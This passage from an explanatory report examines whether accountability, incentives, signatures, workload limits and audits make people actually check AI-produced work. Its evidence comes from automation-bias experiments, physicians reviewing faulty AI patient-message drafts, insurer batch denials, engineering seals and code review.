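Accountability can also lead people to defend a decision instead of re-examining it, especially when they are questioned after committing to it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* may have done this when the judge asked for the missing cases and they sent him more text from ChatGPT, although they also had a motive to hide their mistake.

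People with process accountability must explain how they reached a decision, while people with outcome accountability answer only for the result. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability, because someone judged only on results has a strong reason to defend a bad decision. In law, the negligence standard resembles process accountability and strict liability resembles outcome accountability. The experiments therefore give a psychological reason to prefer negligence, in addition to the financial reason that signers gain more from checking under that standard.

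However, outcome accountability can work better over a long period. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people accountable for their results made more accurate forecasts than people accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But the forecasters regularly found out whether they had been right, while an audit partner may wait years for a restatement, and an architect whose plans nobody audits may never learn of an error.

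### A simulated cockpit with an unreliable assistant

The experiments that most resembled reviewing a machine's work used NASA flight simulation software. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and several gauges. They pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. A computer aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

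Skitka, in *Automation*, compared 80 students working with and without the aid. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they could have caught the errors by glancing at the gauges or the map. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

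Too much faith in the aid does not explain these errors. On average, the students thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. In terms of the checking condition, they overestimated q, the chance of an error, and checking took almost no effort. But they had little to lose by skipping the check. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

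Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of simulation to test whether accountability would help. Some students expected to justify their overall performance in an interview afterwards. Others expected to justify only one aspect of it, which was either the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their joystick control, and a comparison group expected to justify nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or joystick control did not reduce these errors. People therefore seem to put effort into what they will have to explain, so a signer whose employer asks only about turnaround times may become faster without becoming more careful.

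The study also found that students missed events because their attention lapsed, but followed wrong instructions partly because they did not look at the gauges and partly because they trusted the aid over the gauges. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls the failure to look "weak" automation bias and associates it with negligence. In "strong" automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. A penalty for not checking addresses only the weak form, since in the strong form the person has already checked.

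Telling people to verify the aid's instructions worked less well than asking them to account for their accuracy. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some were told that people tend to over-rely on such aids and how to avoid doing so. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

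| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Warned about over-reliance | 2.59 |

Only the warning made a statistically significant difference. The "Verify" label did not, and neither did adding a second crew member, even though the experimenters had told both people to monitor the instruments. The second crew member's lack of effect suggests that countersignatures may not help much, although the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A printed instruction to check may achieve little if nobody asks afterwards whether the person checked.

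A smaller experiment also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to automated cockpits on airline-type scenarios in a simulator, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Whichever group they were in, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. All the pilots already had a licence and a career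 to protect, so having to explain themselves to a researcher may have added little. American accounting firms similarly argued that naming audit partners would add little to existing accountability.

### Paying people to catch an AI's mistakes

Recent experiments with AI have mostly used money instead of an interview. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people online to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They randomly varied three things: whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether a reviewer who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

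The bonus had no consistent effect. Requiring reviewers to supply the correct figure made them more likely to accept a wrong one. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

The result on corrections shows that the checking condition leaves out a cost. A signer who finds an error often has to fix it, argue about it or delay the job. Suppose this costs the signer $5,000. In the report's invented example, the signer loses $500,000 if a missed error is traced to them. If an error has a one-in-ten chance of being traced, missing it costs the signer $50,000 on average, so it is still worth finding. If the chance is one in a hundred, missing it costs $5,000 on average, the same as dealing with it, so the signer gains nothing by finding it, even if the check is free.

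Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how this kind of calculation can lead a perfectly rational person to rely on an AI too much. In their model, a person can accept the AI's answer or work one out. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability P<sub>H</sub>, the person accepts the AI's answer when

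P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, earns 6p for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer at 1p. They will accept the answer of any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time, although they could do much better themselves. If they lost 44p for a wrong answer, they would accept only an AI that was right at least 78% of the time. Liability raises the penalty for a wrong answer in the same way. This reduces the bias towards accepting a less accurate AI's answer, but doesn't quite remove it as long as people want to avoid the effort.

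Holstein and colleagues tested a reward for effort instead of a penalty. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help, in one of three groups that could each earn at most £1.80:

- The baseline group earned 6p for each correct answer, whether they accepted the AI's answer or worked out their own.
- The "static bonus" group earned 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if they had worked it out themselves.
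- The "dynamic bonus" group earned 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p for working it out themselves, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

The dynamic bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the results. The static bonus led people to pursue the bonus in ways that made them less accurate, which may be because it pays them to do work that the AI does better. For the person in the example, working out an answer under the static bonus is worth an average of 3.8p after subtracting the effort, while accepting the AI's answer is worth at most 3p, even if the AI is always right. Rewarding every check may similarly lead to a lot of checking in the wrong places.

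Offering money for correct answers made a small difference in pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), in which participants answered questions alone and with a chatbot. On the maths questions, the group that was offered money was more accurate on average in 19 of 27 comparisons. Some of these comparisons involved no AI, so the results are evidence about effort in general more than about checking an AI's work.

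None of these payments resembles being named as the person responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) comes closer. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI or a colleague, then rated how responsible they were for a bad outcome. The paper proposes that people take more of the blame when their partner is an AI, which might make them more willing to check. But the participants only read about the loans, so the experiment did not measure whether feeling responsible would make people check more closely.

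### Signing at the top of the form

In a well-known 2012 paper in *PNAS*, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They argued that signing first reminded people of their moral standards before they had a chance to cheat. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

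In the paper's two laboratory experiments, 101 and 60 participants reported their own earnings from a puzzle task and could claim more than they were owed. A third experiment covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer who reported their mileage, where a lower figure could mean a cheaper policy. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles on average, against 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom, a difference of about 10%.

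Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) failed to find the effect in six larger experiments with 5,794 participants in all (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). The team included all five original authors. One experiment, with 1,235 people, repeated the first laboratory study and was large enough to detect an effect on the share of people who cheated even if it was one seventh of the size originally reported. The researchers found no significant difference in this experiment in how many people cheated, how much they overclaimed or what expenses they reported.

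Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the insurance customers who signed at the bottom had started with about 15,300 more miles on their odometers, on average, than those who signed at the top. With random assignment and thousands of customers in each group, the starting averages should have been nearly equal. The gap was more than six times as large as the supposed effect.

In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values, but these were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher. Customers had supposedly written the new readings by hand, yet round numbers were no more common than others. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to a statement in *Living #100* by Mazar (2023), one of the original authors. In 2023 Data Colada also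 reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment.

The replications tested where people sign, and they provide less evidence about whether signing matters at all. Kristal and colleagues knew of two experiments, one from each paper, that found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, but considered this too little evidence to draw a conclusion. Other laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after pledging to be honest than without a pledge.

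### Why an honest signer may still not check

Even a reliable method of making people honest on forms might not make them check someone else's work. A driver reporting mileage can read the odometer, and a puzzle-solver knows roughly how many puzzles they finished. Each has the facts and must decide whether to report them honestly and lose some money. A chief executive signing the accounts usually does not know whether they contain an error. Finding out takes work, and a certificate that covers only what the signer knows does not require that work.

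Honesty matters more when a certificate says what checking the signer did, as some judges require for AI-assisted briefs. An honest signer must then do the checking or refuse to sign, so a pledge that made people more truthful might also make them check more. To test this, an experimenter could plant errors in documents and randomly assign reviewers to sign a statement about their checking, sign a vague statement about accuracy, or sign nothing. The signing-first experiments did not test this because their signers were reporting on themselves.

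### From course credit to a licence

A student working for course credit, or someone earning £1.80 for 30 photographs, has very little to lose. The money at stake in these experiments might not justify even a few minutes of effort, so a participant who ignores it could be behaving as the checking condition predicts. The failure of Beck and colleagues' bonus therefore does not show that the threat of losing a licence also fails.

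The participants also had less reason to care about the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The three of the nine that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals accept a machine's mistakes. Experiments in which physicians review faulty AI drafts are a better guide.

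In other ways, the experiments make checking look easier to encourage than it is. Students in the accountability experiments expected questions as soon as they finished, so the chance of having to explain an error seemed high. For a chief executive or a self-certifying architect, that chance is small and the questions may come years later. A near-certain interview within the hour could easily influence behaviour more than a remote risk of a large loss, even if the expected loss is smaller. These experiments did not vary the chance and the size of the loss separately, so they cannot show whether a heavier penalty makes up for weak enforcement.

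Errors were also much more common than in most professional work. The aid in the simulated cockpit failed on 12 of 100 events, and Holstein and colleagues chose photographs on which people would often do better than the AI. A signer who sees one serious error in several hundred documents gets far less practice at finding errors and has more reason to expect the next document to be correct. The sessions were short too. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, and that in earlier studies an experimenter was usually present as an authority figure.

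Wilkins tried to remove the influence of a supervising authority figure by having 40 people play a resource-sharing game with a computer agent unsupervised. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The study, later published by León, Chiou and Wilkins as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, suggests that people can respond to accountability without being supervised, but sharing resources with a machine is a different task from finding its mistakes.

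## Doctors, engineers and programmers who approve AI-produced work

Doctors and engineers who approve an AI system's work can lose their licence over a dangerous mistake, a risk that volunteers in most laboratory experiments did not face. Programmers usually have no licence to lose, but a software project's records show who approved what. Several recent studies have measured how much these reviewers change, how much they approve without comment and, less often, how many errors they miss. AI can now produce replies, drawings and code much faster than a person can check them, so reviewers also have more and more work to check.

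### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

American patients often write to their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, which the doctor can edit before sending. The doctor is responsible for the advice but does not sign a separate certificate.

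Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in these drafts, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies to review and edit. Fourteen of the replies were sound. The other four contained serious errors:

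- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts. Only five noticed the problem in a reply about a sick child. One physician corrected all four drafts.

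Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted these physicians as having checked the draft.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less watchful. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because the share of faulty drafts did not vary. If it is right, doctors may miss an even larger share of errors in practice, where probably fewer than four in 18 drafts contain serious ones. In one study of cancer patients' messages, about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

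The result also does not separate physicians who did not look for errors from those who looked and missed them. If all 20 did check carefully, their checks caught about a third of the errors, so d in the checking condition would be about 0.33 instead of the 0.7 in the invented example. The $300 check in that example would then be worth only about $333 to the signer, and it would not be worth doing if the chance of being held responsible were slightly lower.

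### What the simulation leaves out

No patient would receive these replies, so the physicians could not harm anyone or be sued. They also didn't know the patients. A doctor who knows that a child has diabetes, or can phone the parents, might catch an error that is easy to miss in a simulation. On the other hand, doctors in a clinic answer messages between appointments, often late in the day, and without expecting a researcher to read their replies.

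The experiment had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some of the 20 might have given outdated vaccine advice without AI, so it is unclear how many of the errors the drafts caused. Five of the 20 physicians (25%) caught that error, but with so few people, the true share who would catch it could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

Doctors using these tools in real clinics, by contrast, ignore most of the drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, collected results from 23 studies. In one pilot, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and in another they used an average of 20%. In a third they used 17.5%, rising later to about 36%, and only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing.

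Those figures are more reassuring than Biro's. If the 17.5% and the 2.6% are both shares of all the drafts, about one in seven of the drafts that clinicians used went out nearly unchanged. But clinicians may have rejected drafts for their tone or length without noticing any medical error. The pilots measured how many drafts clinicians used and how much they edited them, not how many errors reached patients. The pilots also used GPT-4, an early model. As the drafts improve, doctors will probably use more of them and edit them less, so these measures would look worse even if patients received better advice.

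### What it costs to correct a draft

Checking an AI-drafted reply takes time, and so does fixing it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much fixing such drafts would need. They trained AI models on 144,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system and drew their test messages from another 2,000. The hospital did not allow the models to answer live messages, so the researchers had a judge model compare each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and never observed a clinician editing a draft.

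The judge model counted what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it. The researchers combined the two into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the draft contains everything in the clinician's reply and nothing else. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a list of themes that good replies cover, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its draft contained about 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the draft matched anything the clinician had written. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing.

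However, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that, by this measure, even a competent colleague's reply would need heavy editing. A draft can therefore score low without being wrong, and a doctor who sends a draft that differs from what they would have written may be exercising good judgement.

The differences in content matter more for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller AI models, without special prompting or training, did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested she might need to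 adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

A missing question is harder to notice than a wrong sentence, because nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to think of it. In Biro's experiment, the draft about the sick child had a similar fault. It read as sensible advice about stomach viruses, and a physician had to think of diabetes to see the problem.

The announcement also says that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing replies. The study did not time anyone, and the university says measuring editing time is future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed that a draft is much help only if the doctor needs to edit less than 30% of it. Studies that timed clinicians have found small effects, with some showing time added and others time saved. One of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed found that doctors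 with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. A New York University study found that drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds per message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

The software can save doctors so little time that those who check every draft properly may save none. A health system that bought it to save time then faces an awkward choice, because the easiest way to save more is for doctors to check less.

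### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

Some evidence seems to show that doctors are much better reviewers than Biro's experiment suggests. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. They credit human review with reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. An error is clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

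The two percentages come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, the 2018 study that found many errors in hospital discharge summaries and office notes after doctors had signed them. Each is the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error. Doctors dictated the notes in 2016 to software that only transcribed speech, and a professional transcriptionist corrected the result before any doctor reviewed it.

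| Version of the 217 notes | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of faulty notes fell by 121, and transcriptionists had corrected 106 of those (88%) before they reached the doctor. Transcriptionists also removed 427 of the 447 errors that were corrected. They had no licence at stake and did not sign the notes, but correcting text was their whole job.

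The doctors contributed less, but they removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them, compared with 29% of all errors, so they seem to have concentrated on the more serious ones. They also added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37, which suggests that many of them read what they signed.

Others clearly did not read closely. Transcriptionists marked words they could not make out with a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. These are harder to overlook than a wrong dose in a fluent sentence, but 16 of the signed notes still contained them. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

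The newer software that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed usually leaves the correction to the doctor. If the doctors in the 2018 study had received the raw drafts and still removed half of the clinically significant errors, about 240 would have remained instead of 21. They might have done better, because many of the raw errors were obvious nonsense. But AI-written notes contain less of this nonsense and more mistakes that sound plausible. The review cites estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contain invented material, and that 44% of those could cause major harm if left uncorrected. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

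### Denials signed in batches

Doctors at the insurer Cigna approved a computer's decisions too quickly to review them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company used a system called PxDx to flag claims in which the diagnosis did not match the tests or procedures that Cigna would pay for. A company doctor then signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

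Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. Although patients could still end up with the bill, Cigna said the reviews did not stop anyone from getting care because they took place after treatment.

Signing denials in batches showed that the doctors were not checking individual cases, even if every denial was correct. Cigna also had a financial incentive to leave wrong denials uncorrected, because each one saved it money unless the patient appealed, and it had expected only about 5% of patients to do so. As with the foreclosure affidavits, the employer set the volume of work, and mistakes harmed other people.

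In July 2023, patients sued Cigna, but not the doctors who had signed, in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge let part of the lawsuit proceed, including a claim that Cigna had broken the terms of health plans under which a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was necessary. At that early stage the judge ruled only on whether the patients had a case and made no finding about what the doctors did.

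State legislatures have also responded. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

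The Arizona wording is more useful against batch signing, because a doctor who approves 50 denials with one click has not reviewed each one. If a law requires only that a doctor make the decision, an insurer can argue that the click was the decision. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a doctor could technically comply by opening each file for a few seconds. Insurers' systems record when a doctor opens and closes a file, so a regulator could request those records and at least identify reviews that were too short to be real.

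### Engineers who must be able to do the work themselves

Under existing engineering rules, an engineer may seal work drafted by someone else only if the engineer was in responsible charge of it. Software has no licence and cannot explain its reasons the way a junior engineer can, so licensing boards and professional societies have had to decide what responsible charge of its output involves.

North Carolina's 2025 guidelines require a licensed engineer or surveyor who uses AI to be able to reproduce its output without AI. This protects the public from people who use the software to work outside their field. An engineer who could not have designed a retaining wall by hand is unlikely to notice a program's bad design. The rule therefore raises d, the chance that a check finds an error.

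But an engineer who could reproduce a result has not necessarily checked it. The engineers of the Hyatt Regency walkways could have calculated the strength of the connection that failed, but did not. An engineer could meet the North Carolina requirement on every project and still seal AI-produced drawings without reading them, although that would break the older duty of responsible charge.

In a 2024 ethics opinion, the National Society of Professional Engineers considered how an unnamed "Engineer A" had reviewed AI-produced work. The engineer had used AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare design documents for changes to the site's groundwater system. A more senior colleague who used to review Engineer A's work had retired. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly against professional journals, but reviewed the design documents only "at a high level". The client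 then found that the documents had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The society's ethics board did not object to using AI to draft either document. It concluded that Engineer A had failed to keep responsible charge of the design by not checking it in enough detail. The board's opinions are advisory, but licensing boards and courts may consult them when deciding what a competent engineer would have done.

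Only one of the two duties takes more time as the volume of work grows. An engineer who can design a drainage system by hand can do so whether the software produces five designs a week or 50, so the North Carolina requirement can be met at any volume. But a detailed review takes time for every drawing. If it takes an hour per sheet, an engineer can review about 40 sheets in a working week. An engineer who seals 200 in that time has either had help or reviewed them in less detail.

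Firms could hire more licensed engineers to check work, or seal less of it. Either would use up some of the savings that led them to adopt AI. Engineers can also review selectively, spending most of their time on connections, loads and exits and little on the title block. They have long reviewed junior colleagues' drawings this way, because they know what beginners get wrong. They have much less experience of what AI gets wrong, and a model can make a mistake where no trained person would.

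### Twice as much code to review

Software companies can measure this pressure better than engineering firms, because their systems record every review. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and then approves or sends back for corrections. The approval records the colleague's name, but it is rarely a certification signature, because programmers seldom face personal legal penalties for approving bad code.

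*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

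| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read those requests carefully, but the requests were also longer, as the median rose from 35 changed lines to 61.

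Human reviewers did somewhat more work after the company introduced its target, but the amount of code grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterward. The number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, but their share fell to 21%. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The target counted completed pull requests, so a careful review that delayed one made the target harder to meet. As in the cockpit experiments, people put their effort into what they would have to answer for.

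Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a common sign of a problem, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after completing an AI-written change. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious errors before, the automated reviewers may have caught them instead, or the AI-written code may have been good. He and colleagues regard the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss service failures, defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

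Public code shows a similar but more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the study's term for what seem to be people running many AI agents at once. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

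### What a Linux developer signs

The Linux kernel project requires people to sign for the AI-written code they submit, which most software companies do not. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone, and thousands of people contribute to it. Each contribution must carry a "Signed-off-by" line naming the person who submits it. Under the project's rules, AI agents may not add this line, because only a human can legally make the certification it represents. Anyone who submits AI-written code must review all of it, sign it and take full responsibility for it. They are also expected to name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

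The rule prevents a contributor from blaming the software. The kernel's public history records who signed each change, which makes errors easy to trace, so a is high in the checking condition. The contributor mostly loses reputation, but that can matter a great deal to someone who needs the maintainers, the senior developers in charge of each part of the kernel, to accept their next contribution. A maintainer who has had to clean up one careless submission can refuse to look at another from the same person.

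By signing, a Linux contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the project adopted in 2004 after a company claimed that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not that the code works or that anyone has read it. Signing AI-written code without reading it breaks the project's rules, but the certificate may still be true.

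AI also makes the certificate harder to sign with confidence. Programmers know whether they copied code from a former employer, but they usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced part of somebody else's program, even if they read the code more carefully.

Another line in the kernel's records, "Reviewed-by", is closer to a statement about checking. A developer who adds it to a change declares that they have carried out a technical review, raised any problems with the submitter and believe the change is sound, but that they do not guarantee the code will work. That is a reasonable promise to ask of a volunteer. It is also more specific than a silent approval at a company, because someone who adds the line without reading the code has made a false statement even if the code works.

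## What would make a signature on AI-produced work depend on checking

In the invented example, a check costing $300 was worth only $70 to the signer once better drafts cut the share of documents with a serious error from 2% to 0.2%. People who sign an AI system's work are in the same position if the work is good enough that serious errors are rare. The table shows how far each term of the checking condition would have to change, with the others fixed, before the signer gained by checking again.

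| Term | In the example | Needed for checking to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (q) | 0.2% | More than 0.86% |
| Chance that the check finds it (d) | 70% | Impossible, since even 100% makes the check worth only $100 |
| Chance that a missed error comes back to the signer (a) | 10% | More than 43% |
| The signer's loss (L) | $500,000 | More than $2.1 million |
| Cost of the check (c) | $300 | Less than $70 |

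Signers would have more reason to check AI-produced work if they were more likely to be caught signing without checking, if checking were easier, or if they expected to find more errors. Nobody wants the AI to make more mistakes, but an employer can plant some for signers to find. Relying on a $2.1 million penalty is impractical because few signers have that much to lose.

### Limits on how much one person signs

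A daily limit on approvals gives signers less reason to skim. Checking still takes just as long, but a signer who may approve only 40 items a day can't use the time saved by skimming them to approve more.

American laboratories work under a limit of this kind when their staff read cervical smears. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, one person may screen at most 100 slides in eight hours and 12.5 in an hour, which allows 4.8 minutes for each. Staff must record how many slides they read and how long they spent. The hourly limit stops anyone from rushing through the day's slides in a few hours.

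Just by counting signatures, inspectors can enforce a limit on how many documents a person signs each day. Under such a limit, the 400 documents a day that Jeffrey Stephan signed for GMAC would have stood out long before a lawyer questioned him.

Many employers instead set a minimum. Since 2007 the US Social Security Administration has expected the judges who hear its disability cases to decide or dismiss 500 to 700 a year. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 47 of the 54 judges it surveyed thought this was too many. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012) reported that the busiest judge closed 3,620 cases in fiscal 2010, or about 14 every working day.

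But having enough time doesn't make a signer honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each audit team may visit at most 15 factories a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of the readings under this system falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The factories chose and paid their auditors, so even an auditor with plenty of time had a reason to report what the client wanted.

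### A record that takes a check to fill in

A signed record of the checks made works like the certificates that some judges require for AI-assisted briefs, because a signer who falsely records a check can't then claim to have honestly believed the work was correct. Under a negligence standard, the record also protects a careful signer.

A general statement is much less useful. *Aviation Security* reports that nine of the ten American airports GAO contacted used "read and sign" binders to teach baggage screeners about changes in procedure. Screeners signed to confirm they had read each change, but they told GAO that this did not ensure they understood how to apply it.

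A better record requires details that the signer can get only by checking, such as the balance shown in the bank statement or the name of the person they telephoned. Some English crematoria used this approach by requiring the second doctor to question someone besides the treating doctor, and doctors there nearly always complied. For AI-written work, the software can also log which source documents the signer opened and for how long, though this doesn't prove that the signer read them.

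The record takes time to complete, so it raises c. If it adds $50 to a $300 check, the signer has more reason to skip both, unless someone is likely to compare the record with the facts.

### Audits that report back to the signer

Duflo and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a reformed system, which changed four things:

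- The regulator's scheme assigned the auditor, so the factory could not choose one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of taking the measurements.
- An independent agency returned unannounced to a random 20% of sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed.

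Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

Under the old rules, auditors who filed inaccurate reports could already lose their certification. But few people checked the reports, and factories and auditors said that one could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the price of doing the work. The experiment raised the chance of a report being checked from almost nothing. Because it introduced all four changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the repeat visits. An employer who audits its signers but still rewards them for fast approvals may see much less improvement.

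An audit also gives signers little reason to check their work if failing it carries no penalty. In New York, an architect whose self-certified plans fail an audit can usually fix them without being penalized.

Random audits work best when errors are common. At q = 0.002, a would have to exceed 43%. If auditors find 70% of the errors in the documents they examine, and one missed error in ten comes back to the signer some other way, auditors would have to examine more than half of all documents. Even that assumes an error costs the signer the full $500,000 when an auditor finds it before it hurts anyone.

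Telling signers the results also has mixed effects. Signers who underestimated the error rate will check more, but those who learn that only two documents in a thousand contain an error have good reason to stop checking.

### Test images in airport baggage

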